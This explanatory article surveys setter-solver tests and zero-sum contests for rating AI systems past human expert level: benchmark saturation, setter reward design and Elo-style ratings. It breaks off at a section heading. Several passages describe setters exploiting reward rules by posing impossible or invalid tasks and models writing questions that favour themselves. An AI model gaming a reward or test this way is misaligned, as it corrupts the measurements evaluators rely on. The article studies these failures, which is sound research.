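# Setter-solver tests and zero-sum contests for evaluating AI systems beyond human expert level

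## Why do tests written by people run out, and what could replace them?

Setter-solver tests and zero-sum contests measure what an AI system can do without needing an examiner more able than the system. In a setter-solver test, one system writes tasks and another tries to solve them. In a zero-sum contest, two systems play a game such as chess, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Researchers have turned to both because the usual tests, which people write and mark, stop working once AI systems outperform the people who write them.

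The usual test is a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of tasks, an answer key, and a rule for scoring a system's answers, most often by the percentage it gets right. The scores are useful for comparing systems only while the benchmark contains discriminating tasks, meaning tasks that some of the systems solve and others fail. Once every system solves every task, they all score 100%, even if one is far more capable than the others.

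### How fast benchmarks saturate

Researchers call this state saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines it in a way that anyone can compute from a leaderboard. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

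Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth systems' scores by the standard error of that gap. It converts the result, R, to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error of that 1-point gap was 3.4 points, so R was about 0.3 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

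Of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, but that count depends on the choice of formula. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the size of each test set with its square root, which makes every score gap look noisier. With the full 500 problems in the formula, MATH-500 would get an index of about 0.14, although even then a one-point gap would fail the usual 95% significance test. When they recomputed the index with full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the ordering from fresh to worn out is fairly solid.

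The measures that designers usually rely on did little to delay saturation. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, though only four of the 60 were secret. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no difference, and multilingual benchmarks looked durable mainly because they were young. Larger test sets did better, partly because the index takes size into account. Expert-curated sets were also less saturated than others of comparable age. Regular updates did not always prevent saturation. LiveBench's maintainers keep updating its questions, but it had an index of 0.99, with its top systems bunched around 79%.

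Expert curation is therefore the most promising defence on that list, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has taken it about as far as any test has. Mathematics professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each author spent some weeks on a small piece of original research and turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not be able to solve some of them for decades.

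FrontierMath Tier 4 opened on 11 July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI whose title begins "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen". *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave 6.3% for the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and zero for most of its leading rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and by December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol about a week later, in a run by Epoch AI. Only 41 problems counted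 towards the scores by then, so the two models differed by a single problem.

Two things may explain part of the rise in FrontierMath scores, though neither changes the overall trend. OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it, which might have helped its models. But Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, had already scored 90.2%. In June 2026 Epoch AI also corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so part of the late rise may come from fixing the test.

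### What people can no longer do

A second problem would remain even if experts could always think of harder questions. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* that a benchmark needs four distinct human abilities, and that each fails as AI systems surpass their examiners. They call the situation in which at least one has failed the "post-comprehension regime".

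A usable test question must be too hard for current models, have a definite answer, and take a reasonable amount of effort to write. Few people can write such questions at the edge of research, and they have other work to do. Making an ordinary problem longer or more complicated is a poor substitute because, according to Marro and colleagues, it tends to add ambiguity faster than difficulty.

Someone must also supply correct answers, which is difficult even for experts. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, including those in the easier tiers. By the June revision, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of these problems. Epoch AI had two language models screen the set, then asked mathematicians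 to check it problem by problem. The experts could still recognise a mistake once a model had pointed to it, but they had not produced a reliable answer key by themselves.

Whole solutions are also difficult to grade, which matters wherever a numerical answer alone is not enough. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the results. Reviewers can do this a few times a year, but they cannot grade the volume of work that AI systems now produce. In the same month, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by one of its models on a single day. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the results had a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every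 step of a proof.

Machine checking of this sort removes much of the burden, and Marro and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about it. They argue that if an AI system writes the formal proof, people end up trusting the system they meant to evaluate. But the proof checker verifies the steps regardless of who wrote them, so a person needs to read only the statement being proved. Their other two objections are stronger. First, the formal statement may not express the problem people had in mind. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched. Second, many tasks, especially outside mathematics and programming, have no formal statement to check.

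The last ability is telling a hard question from a broken one. A question that nobody can solve may need a new idea, but it may also omit a condition, assume background that the reader lacks, or have no answer. Someone has to solve the question, or come close, to find out which. The problem gets worse as a benchmark nears saturation, because only the few questions still unsolved can separate the best systems, and broken questions make up a growing share of them.

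Mathematicians can also test AI systems on problems that no one has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked them to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Lean checks the proofs, so the test needs no answer key or human graders. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero. This puts Astra ahead but doesn't rank the other four, because a test can't distinguish between systems that all score zero, just as it can't distinguish between systems that all get perfect scores. The supply of open problems is also shrinking. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier systems as already superhuman at finding solutions to them, and most fields have no comparable list.

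### The duel of 1535

The alternative is to let the contestants examine each other, as Italian mathematicians did in the sixteenth century. Their reputations, pupils and salaries depended on public duels in which each man set problems for the other. In the most famous duel, the contestants knew more about the subject than anyone who might have examined them.

Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer in Bologna, found how to solve cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q but never published the rule. According to MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia*, on his deathbed he taught it to his student Antonio Maria Fior. Fior began to boast that he could solve cubics and soon faced Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, in a contest. In Tartaglia's own account, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, each man wrote thirty problems, sealed them and left them with a notary, Iacomo di Zambelli.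 Each then had forty or fifty days to work on the other's set, and whoever solved more would win. According to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, the stakes included a tavern dinner for every problem left unsolved.

The agreement called for problems "each of a different kind". Tartaglia kept to it, but all thirty problems Fior set reduce to the one type of equation he had learned to solve. In one, a tree 12 braccia (arm's lengths) high breaks so that the part left standing is the cube root of the part broken off. In another, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of his capital. With y for the cube root, these become y³ + y = 12 and y³ + y = 500.

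Tartaglia had worked out the rule for himself just in time. Katscher (2011), in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*, dates the discovery to 12 February 1535, eight days before the solutions were due. By Tartaglia's account, it came eight days before the sealed problems were collected, which fits better with a deposit on 22 February. Tartaglia solved Fior's thirty problems in two hours, while Fior solved none of his.

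Several features of the arrangement made this possible. The notary needed no algebra, since he only had to keep two sealed packets. An outside examiner who trusted the standard treatise of the day, by Luca Pacioli, would have struck out Fior's problems as unanswerable, because it declared that no general rule could solve such equations. The seals kept each man from changing his problems after seeing the other's. Answers were easy to check by putting the number back into the equation. And because each man had to solve problems as well as set them, neither could win just by asking hard questions.

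By custom, a contestant could not pose a problem that he was unable to solve himself. Modern designers have had to reinvent this rule, which researchers now call a feasibility gate: a task counts only if someone, usually the setter, has shown that it is well posed and solvable. In 1535 the rule was only an informal agreement, and according to History News Network, Tartaglia's acquaintance Zuanne da Coi had broken it five years earlier. In 1539 Gerolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, used a stronger safeguard. He sent Tartaglia two questions by a messenger, who carried the solutions separately to hand over if Tartaglia failed. These solutions were committed answers, meaning that the setter fixed them before anyone attempted the task.

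The duel also had a weakness that later versions share. The rules let Fior submit a set of problems that tested for only one secret. If Tartaglia had not worked out that secret, the score might well have been nil to nil, and there would have been no evidence about which mathematician was better, only that each could baffle the other.

### Setters, solvers and games

In a setter-solver test, AI systems take the places of Fior and Tartaglia. The setter creates a task for others, and the solver attempts it. Papers also call the setter an author, proposer or benchmarker, and the solver an answerer. Most designs have every system play both roles, so they measure both how well a system solves tasks and how well it finds tasks that others fail. Marro and colleagues built their protocol, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, on this pattern.

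A zero-sum game with fixed rules needs no setter. In such a game, the two sides' payoffs always add up to zero. If a win counts as +1, a loss counts as −1, and a draw gives both sides 0. Chess starts from the same position under the same rules for a beginner and for a world champion, and the opponent's play makes a particular game hard.

Setter-solver tests and zero-sum games differ in where the difficulty comes from. In a setter-solver test the contestants create the tasks, while in a game the task stays fixed and the opponent's play makes it difficult. Payoffs do not distinguish the two designs, since a setter-solver test can also award each task to one side at the other's expense. In both, the challenge can grow as the contestants improve, though this does not settle whether contests avoid saturation altogether.

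A zero-sum game such as chess needs no question writers, answer key or expert graders, because a program can apply the rules to decide who has won. But it measures skill at that game, and any wider conclusion needs further evidence. In a setter-solver test, the setter can write tasks in any field it knows, which keeps the test close to the abilities people care about. Someone or something still has to decide whether each task is fair and each answer correct, and human examiners had begun to fail at this.

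## How should a setter be rewarded so that its tasks are hard but fair?

The obvious rule, which gives the setter a point whenever the solver fails, rewards impossible tasks most. If the solver succeeds with probability s, the setter expects 1 − s points per task, and it can make s zero by leaving a necessary fact out of a question or setting an equation with no solution. Under this rule, Fior would not have needed his secret method for solving cubics, because he could have stumped Tartaglia with thirty unanswerable questions.

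In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Some researchers in this field ran into this problem when they let one agent set practice tasks for another. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tested a setter that gains whatever the solver loses. This is called minimax, because the setter minimises the score that the solver tries to maximise. The setter built small mazes by placing a start, a goal and some blocks, and it produced mazes with no path to the goal.

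In another experiment, the setter pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues at first limited the setter's force to a tenth of the robot's own, then raised the limit step by step. Once they removed the limit, the setter could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training.

An impossible task wastes the solver's time in training and spoils the result in an evaluation, because the setter earns a point for a task that can't distinguish stronger solvers from weaker ones.

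### Setters that solve their own tasks

The oldest solution is the custom of the Italian duellists, who could pose only problems they could solve themselves. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) builds this rule into the way a setter poses a task. It uses two versions of the same agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by carrying it out. In a small maze, for example, she might turn on a light and open a door before handing over to Bob. Bob must then either undo what she did or start afresh and bring the maze to the same final state.

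Alice earns γ × max(0, b − a), where a and b are the numbers of steps that she and Bob take, and γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, b is the number of steps that were left in the time limit when he took over. With a limit of 80 steps, Alice earns 60γ if Bob fails a task that took her 10 steps, but only 20γ if it took her 30. She therefore does best by looking for the simplest tasks that Bob can't do.

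Practice against Alice helped Bob learn other tasks sooner. On an exercise from the strategy game StarCraft, it also led to a better final result than a standard exploration bonus, but on a swimming task it only made learning faster. The gate carries over to an evaluation, but these findings about learning don't, because an evaluation doesn't train the contestants.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, fully reversible world, once neither agent can do better by changing its own behaviour, Alice (the setter) earns nothing and Bob (the solver) always takes the shortest route. Their argument requires Alice to be able to switch to any task, whereas real training changes her behaviour only a little at a time. A setter's score of zero might therefore mean that the solver has no weaknesses left, or that the setter has stopped finding them.

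The setter can be required to commit to an answer when it submits a task, and a verifier can check that answer before the solver begins. This keeps out impossible tasks, such as equations with no solution, but it doesn't guarantee that a task tests the solver's ability. Suppose the setter writes down a random number from 1 to 10 and asks the solver to guess it. The setter's answer passes the check, but any solver, however able, will fail nine times in ten on average.

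A setter can have the correct answer to a task without being able to work it out. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to plant bugs in working software and then repair them. The setter must supply tests that the original code passes and the damaged code fails, so a repair must exist. But the setter knows the repair only because it saw the original code. Trapdoor tasks give the setter an extreme form of this advantage, because it builds them around a secret answer.

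The gate can also reject fair tasks. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had language models ask each other what a piece of code would output. Running the code gave the right answer whether or not the setter knew it. When the researchers kept only the questions that their setter got right more than 55% of the time, one of the six models, Claude Haiku 3.5, had none left. Four of the other five did best on their own questions.

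Gould and colleagues take this as evidence that models can write questions that favour themselves. But part of the effect comes from the filter, which keeps the questions a setter got right and drops the ones it got wrong. For the same reason, a system's results on its own questions shouldn't count towards its score as a solver.

### Tasks of intermediate difficulty

A feasibility gate lets through tasks that are far too easy. Designers of training methods therefore reward the setter for difficulty that stops short of impossible. They let the solver try each task several times and use the share of successes as s. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), where a language model learns from tasks that it sets itself, the setter earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing if s is 0 or 1. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this as a common choice. Wei and colleagues use a harsher version:

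- −1 if the task fails the validity checks
- −α if the solver always fails or always succeeds
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise, with α set to 0.8

Under either formula, the setter's reward is highest when the solver succeeds rarely, but it drops sharply if the solver never succeeds. With the formula of Wei and colleagues, the setter gets about 0.78 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts and −0.8 if it fails all eight.

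Other designs reward the setter most when the solver succeeds half the time, using the formula 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the solver's success rate. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried this in place of the *Absolute Zero* formula, and the model's final accuracy fell by 2%. The best target success rate is therefore unsettled, even for training.

An evaluator wants to compare solvers with different limits, so a single target success rate is probably the wrong aim, even though a solver may learn most from tasks near its own limit. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) offers a more useful approach. Its setter proposes goals for an agent in a simulated room or grid. For each goal, the setter receives a requested success rate f, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A separate model, the judge, predicts the log-odds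 J that the agent will succeed. Training penalises the setter by (J − log(f/(1 − f)))², so it learns to produce easy, medium and hard goals on request. When the requested rates were 25%, 50% and 75%, the agent's actual success rates were close but slightly higher.

Intermediate difficulty is a weak sign that a task is good. In the guessing game, the success rate s is 0.1, which earns the setter 0.9 under the *Absolute Zero* formula. A task that two systems each solve half the time has intermediate difficulty but doesn't separate them. A task that one system always solves and the other never solves would be ideal for separating them, but it earns the setter nothing if the reward depends on either system alone. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a related failure in training, where success rates went to 0 or 1 as the solver's attempts lost their variety, leaving the setter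 with no reward to learn from.

The reward fails more seriously when nobody has the correct answers. R-Zero, a method for training models to reason, treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the setter most when half of the attempts match it. This in effect rewards disagreement among the solver's answers, which an invalid question can cause just as a hard one does.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trains its solver only on questions with an intermediate level of agreement. This filter is meant to select for difficulty, but in the fifth round it favored invalid questions, as only 27.64% of the questions it kept were valid.

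Li and colleagues then let the solver declare a question invalid. If more than half of its attempts at a question declare it invalid, the setter loses points. Otherwise the setter earns min(s, 1 − s), where s is now the level of agreement, provided that the question isn't a repeat. After ten rounds, their solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks had risen by 5.75 points, while R-Zero's had fallen by 11.57. But they had first taught the solver to recognise invalid questions using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol, and evaluators of the most capable systems have no stronger model to supply such labels.

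### The gap between a strong and a weak solver

Dennis and colleagues dealt with impossible and trivial tasks together by adding another solver. In their method, PAIRED, the setter has an ally that attempts the same tasks as the agent in training. The setter's reward is the regret:

regret = ally's score − trained agent's score

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the setter earns 0 − 0 = 0 for an impossible task and 1 − 1 = 0 for a trivial one. It earns a full point only when its ally succeeds and the other agent fails. If the score includes a bonus for speed, the setter does best with the easiest task that its ally can solve and the other agent can't.

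The idea comes from decision theory, where regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. Suppose a cautious strategy scores 0 in each of two environments, while a bold one scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Someone who looks only at the worst result picks the cautious strategy, because its worst score is 0 and the bold strategy's is −1. But the cautious strategy can fall short of the best available result by 100 points and the bold one by only 1, so someone who minimises the largest possible regret picks the bold strategy.

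Dennis and colleagues proved a general version of this. If every success is clearly better than every failure, and some strategy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the worst regret leads to such a strategy. They also showed that an agent trained by PAIRED would learn to minimise its worst regret, but only if each side finds its best possible play, which training can't guarantee.

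In mazes designed by a person, agents trained with PAIRED did better than agents trained with two other methods. Over ten trials for each of five training runs, the PAIRED agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another, called Maze, in 18%. Agents trained against a minimax setter solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on randomly placed blocks solved neither.

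Regret comes closest of these rewards to what an evaluator wants, because a task with high regret by definition discriminates between solvers. But regret needs a solver strong enough to show that a task is feasible. A task that neither solver can complete gets no reward, even if it is fair, and for the most capable systems there may be no stronger solver.

Another problem is that regret is −1 when the supposedly weaker system succeeds and the stronger one fails. A setter that maximises regret therefore avoids the tasks that would show an evaluator that the two systems were ranked the wrong way round.

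Chance can also create a gap between equally able systems. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the ally's best attempt with the other system's average. If both systems make ten independent attempts at the guessing game, the ally has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of hitting the number at least once, while the other system's average is 10%. The setter can therefore expect a regret of 0.55 from a task that involves no skill.

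*SPADE* (2026) adapts regret to language models without a second solver. The setter writes a short hint for each task, and the same model attempts the task with and without it. The setter's reward is the difference between the average results. In one example the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65. Low results even with the hint suggest that a task is out of reach. However, a hint may supply a fact that the task should have included, in which case the setter is rewarded as much for withholding information as for posing a hard problem.

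### Variety and relevance

If a setter is rewarded only for the difficulty of each task, it can keep setting the same task once it finds one that earns a high reward, much as Fior did with his thirty cubics. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' swimming experiment, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction. They explain that she "only wants to find the single hardest thing for Bob" and has no reason to explore everything else he finds hard.

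A penalty for repetition helps only if it can detect repeats. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round questions by the underlying problem, the three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero penalises repeated questions, but it detects them by comparing their wording, and it had split questions of the most common type into 22 groups.

Racanière and colleagues made variety part of the setter's objective, which has three terms:

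- **Validity:** whether any agent could achieve the goal. The setter minimises the average of −log p(g) over goals g that the agent has already reached, where p(g) is, roughly, the setter's probability of proposing g. This makes it more likely to propose goals that are known to be possible.
- **Feasibility:** the present agent's chance of success, which the setter matches to the requested rate f.
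- **Coverage:** the spread of the proposals. The setter minimises the average of log p(g) over the goals it proposes, which pushes it to spread them out.

In simple settings, some of the three terms were enough. But when the agent had to find two colours side by side in a room, often by moving objects, dropping any one of them made its performance substantially worse. With coverage alone, the setter produced a wide range of goals, but most were impossible for the agent.

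A varied set of hard, solvable tasks can still fail to test the ability an evaluator cares about. Racanière and colleagues give the example of teaching a self-driving car to do flips, which is challenging but useless. They added a further term that pulls the setter towards a sample of the tasks they wanted the agent to master, and in the colour-finding room the agent learned those tasks much faster. An evaluator can use the same method to keep a setter's tasks relevant to the ability being tested, though someone has to choose the sample.

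### A worked example

A contest can combine a feasibility gate with a reward for difficulty in one rule. The setter gains a point if its own answer is right and the opponent fails, and loses a point if its own answer is wrong. If both answer correctly, the score doesn't change. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses an equivalent rule for duels between language models, where a setter's wrong answer gives the opponent a point instead of taking one from the setter.

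Let v be the probability that the setter's answer is right, and s the probability that the opponent solves a valid task. The setter then expects

v(1 − s) − (1 − v)

points per task. The table applies this formula to three tasks and shows how the result would change with a different penalty for a wrong answer.

| Task | v | s | No penalty | One-point penalty | Three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
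| Easy | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| Overambitious | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.78 |

With a one-point penalty, the middling task is clearly the best choice. The easy task is almost always valid but rarely beats the opponent. The overambitious task often beats the opponent, but the setter's mistakes cancel nearly all the gain. The overambitious task would score highest with no penalty, and the easy task would score highest with a three-point penalty. Changing the penalty can therefore change which tasks the contestants set, and possibly which contestant wins.

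Under the one-point rule, the setter can still make quite a few mistakes and come out ahead, as long as v is greater than 1/(2 − s). If the opponent has no chance of solving the task, the setter needs to be right only a little more than half the time.

This score also depends on how accurately the setter estimates its chance of being right. Suppose it sets the overambitious task and estimates that its answer is 85% likely to be right, when the true chance is 60%. It expects about 0.45 points but gets 0.02. A setter can therefore score low either because it is overconfident or because it can't invent hard problems. The score depends on the opponent too, since a task that is moderately hard for one system may be easy for another.

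### Rewards that exist only in a prompt

The calculation assumes that the setter tries to maximise its score. This is a reasonable approximation in reinforcement learning, because training keeps adjusting the setter to raise its reward. A language model that only reads about a reward in its prompt hasn't been trained on it, so it may pursue the reward, misunderstand it or ignore it.

Gould and colleagues told their models that they would earn one point for creating a valid question and one for each question they answered correctly, including their own. These points did not affect the final ranking. They were meant to encourage questions that the setter could answer and its opponents could not, but the setter was promised nothing for an opponent's failure. A model trying only to maximize its own total would have done best to write easy questions.

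Three of the six models began with questions that were too easy for them, and the other three began with questions they couldn't answer themselves. Most moved towards medium difficulty as the game went on, so they seem to have made some use of earlier results. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may not reliably produce the play they intended, so a model's poor result as a setter could reflect the prompt instead of its ability.

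Reassuring results need the same caution. If prompted models never exploit a loophole such as the guessing game, they may not have searched for one. A model trained to maximise the same score might well find it.

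## How are wins and losses turned into ratings, and what does a rating mean?

A system that solves 70% of the tasks it receives may be strong, or it may have faced weak setters. A game player's win rate has the same problem. Evaluators therefore fit a statistical model to the whole table of results, to allow for the difficulty of what each contestant faced. Most use some version of this one:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

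If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability of success is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 95% if ability is three units higher. The model is easier to work with in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

When a solver attempts a task, the model is called the Rasch model, a name from educational testing. When two players meet, the opponent's ability replaces the task's difficulty, and statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve with a different unit. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has language models set mathematics problems for each other and treats every attempt as a match between a solver and a problem. It multiplies Rasch units by 400/ln 10 (about 174) to convert them to Elo points. It also rates each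 language model as an author by the difficulty of its problems. Marro and colleagues use a variant of the statistical model that splits the difficulty term.

On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%, or odds of ten to one. In Henniger and Poesia's puzzle duels, GPT-5.4 finished with 1,746 points and GPT-5.5 with 1,445. That 301-point gap gives GPT-5.4 an expected win rate of 85%, counting a draw as half a win. The true rate could be well above or below 85%, because the 95% intervals are wide, from 1,628 to 1,959 for GPT-5.4 and from 1,360 to 1,565 for GPT-5.5.

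### Fitting three players by hand

Suppose A, B and C each play 20 matches against each of the others. A beats B 15–5 and B beats C 15–5, so the odds are three to one in both cases. Under the model, A's odds against C must then be 3 × 3 = 9 to one, which means a score of 18–2. If A does beat C 18–2, the ratings fit the results perfectly, with A rated 191 points (400 × log₁₀ 3) above B and B 191 points above C.

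Now suppose A beats C only 15–5. No set of ratings can match all three scores, so the fit has to compromise. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proved what the compromise is when every pair plays equally often: each player's predicted total of wins must equal its actual total. Here the totals are 30, 20 and 10. By symmetry, A is as far above B as C is below. If u stands for A's odds against B, A's odds against C are u², and A's total gives

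20u/(1 + u) + 20u²/(1 + u²) = 30

This reduces to the cubic u³ − u² − u − 3 = 0, whose only real root is about 2.13. With B's rating set to zero, A's is +131 and C's is −131. The model now predicts that A beats B 13.6 to 6.4 and C 16.4 to 3.6, but A actually beat each of them 15–5.

Because only the totals matter, very different results can produce the same ratings. If A had won all 20 matches against B, B had won all 20 against C, and A and C had split theirs 10–10, the totals would again be 30, 20 and 10. The ratings would still give A an 82% chance of beating C, although A had won only half of their matches.

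Chess federations update ratings after each game instead of fitting them all at once. The new rating is the old one plus K × (result − predicted result), where K is often 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal and 29 for beating someone rated 400 points higher. Updating after each game suits human players because their strength changes. For fixed AI models, it makes more sense to fit all the results together, as Henniger and Poesia do, and as Xu and colleagues do.

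TrueSkill, a related system that Gould and colleagues used in their code-prediction contest, tracks how much evidence supports each rating. It represents each model's skill as a bell curve that starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, so the skill could be almost anything from 0 to 50. Surprising results move the mean, and results that match expectations narrow the curve.

However, the curve may narrow too quickly. Six models make 15 pairs, and Gould and colleagues updated the ratings for each pair. They therefore used each model's success rate in five comparisons, as if the model had played five independent matches.

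They also tried two rules for deciding who won. If one model answered a question correctly 80% of the time and another 60%, the "relative" rule gave the first model a win. The "absolute" rule set a pass mark of 55%, so both models passed and drew. The relative rule separated the models more clearly because it used more of the information in their scores. Ratings under the absolute rule were still relative, since TrueSkill received only the wins, losses and draws.

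### What a rating leaves out

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no predictions. Evaluators therefore have to set the scale by choosing one model's rating. Henniger and Poesia gave 1,000 points to Claude Haiku 4.5, the model whose name came first alphabetically. Xu and colleagues gave 1,500 to a version of Grok 4.1. Because the starting points differ, a rating of 1,500 in one contest can't be compared with 1,500 in the other.

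Points from different tests aren't comparable in size either. If one player beats another in 60% of single games, with no draws, it leads by 70 points. If the same two players meet in matches of 15 games, the stronger one wins 79% of the matches and leads by 227 points, though neither player has changed. Henniger and Poesia rate whole duels of 14 rounds, while Xu and colleagues rate single attempts at a problem, so a 100-point gap doesn't represent the same difference in skill in the two tests.

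A rating also doesn't show what a system can do. The best player in a club of beginners can have the same rating lead over the other members as a world champion has over other grandmasters. If every model in a pool improved but their win rates against each other stayed the same, their ratings would not change.

This is a serious gap for safety decisions. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. That threshold is absolute. Even if a new model's rating is 300 points above its predecessor's, both models may be able to break in, or neither may. A large jump in rating is a good reason to run further tests, but it can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

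The Rasch model partly solves this problem by placing tasks and solvers on one scale. If breaking into a particular test network had a difficulty of 1,600 and a model had a rating of 1,800, the model's predicted success rate would be 76%. But the rating's absolute meaning comes entirely from the task, which people must choose and understand. The prediction also assumes that the rating measures the ability the task requires, so a rating from mathematics problems would be of little use here.

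### Anchoring to a fixed player

To compare ratings from different dates, evaluators can keep one unchanging solver in the pool as a reference and always give it the same rating. Xu and colleagues anchor their scale this way. If a newcomer next year is rated 400 points above the reference solver, evaluators know its odds against that solver, even if the rest of the pool has changed.

An anchor fixes the starting point of the scale. It has to stay available in exactly the same form, but a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. The anchor's own results are also uncertain. In Henniger and Poesia's table, Claude Haiku 4.5 has an interval of zero width only because they fixed its rating, and the uncertainty about its strength is included in the other models' intervals instead.

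An old anchor also becomes too weak to be informative. A player rated 800 points below its opponent should win about one match in 100, and a player 900 points below about one in 180, so after 100 matches an evaluator could easily see one win, or none, in either case. Adding stronger reference players and linking them in a chain helps, but errors build up along the chain, and each link relies on the assumption that odds multiply. Under that assumption, if A is a three-to-one favorite over B and B is a three-to-one favorite over C, then A is a nine-to-one favorite over C.

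### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, and the model gives each player a 50% chance of winning every match, even though every result is certain. These are the best ratings the model can produce, but they contain no information about who will win.

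Real contests can have such cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a network that judges positions (V) and one with a network that proposes moves (P). V beat P 70% of the time, P always beat Zen, and Zen beat V 60% of the time. Elo ratings, fitted to these and five other programs, wrongly made P the favourite against V and V the favourite against Zen.

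To deal with this, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player two further numbers, c₁ and c₂. They add a term to the difference in ability between players i and j:

c₁(i) × c₂(j) − c₂(i) × c₁(j)

The term changes sign when the players swap places, and it can represent a cycle in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. With this term added, the model correctly predicted the favourite in all three Go pairings, but it no longer produces a single ranking.

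Cycles also make ratings depend on which other players are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have the same rating. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent that it almost always beats, and A another that it almost always loses to. If every pair plays equally often, an Elo fit then puts B about 180 points above A and predicts that B will beat A 74% of the time, even though A still beats B 99% of the time.

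If a pool had no cycles, adding a copy would not distort the ratings, because the rating model would correctly discount the extra wins over a weak opponent. But an evaluator can't assume that a pool has no cycles, and pools of language models contain many closely related models. For example, Henniger and Poesia enter some models twice, once with more time to reason and once with less, as do Xu and colleagues.

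### Ratings that ignore copies

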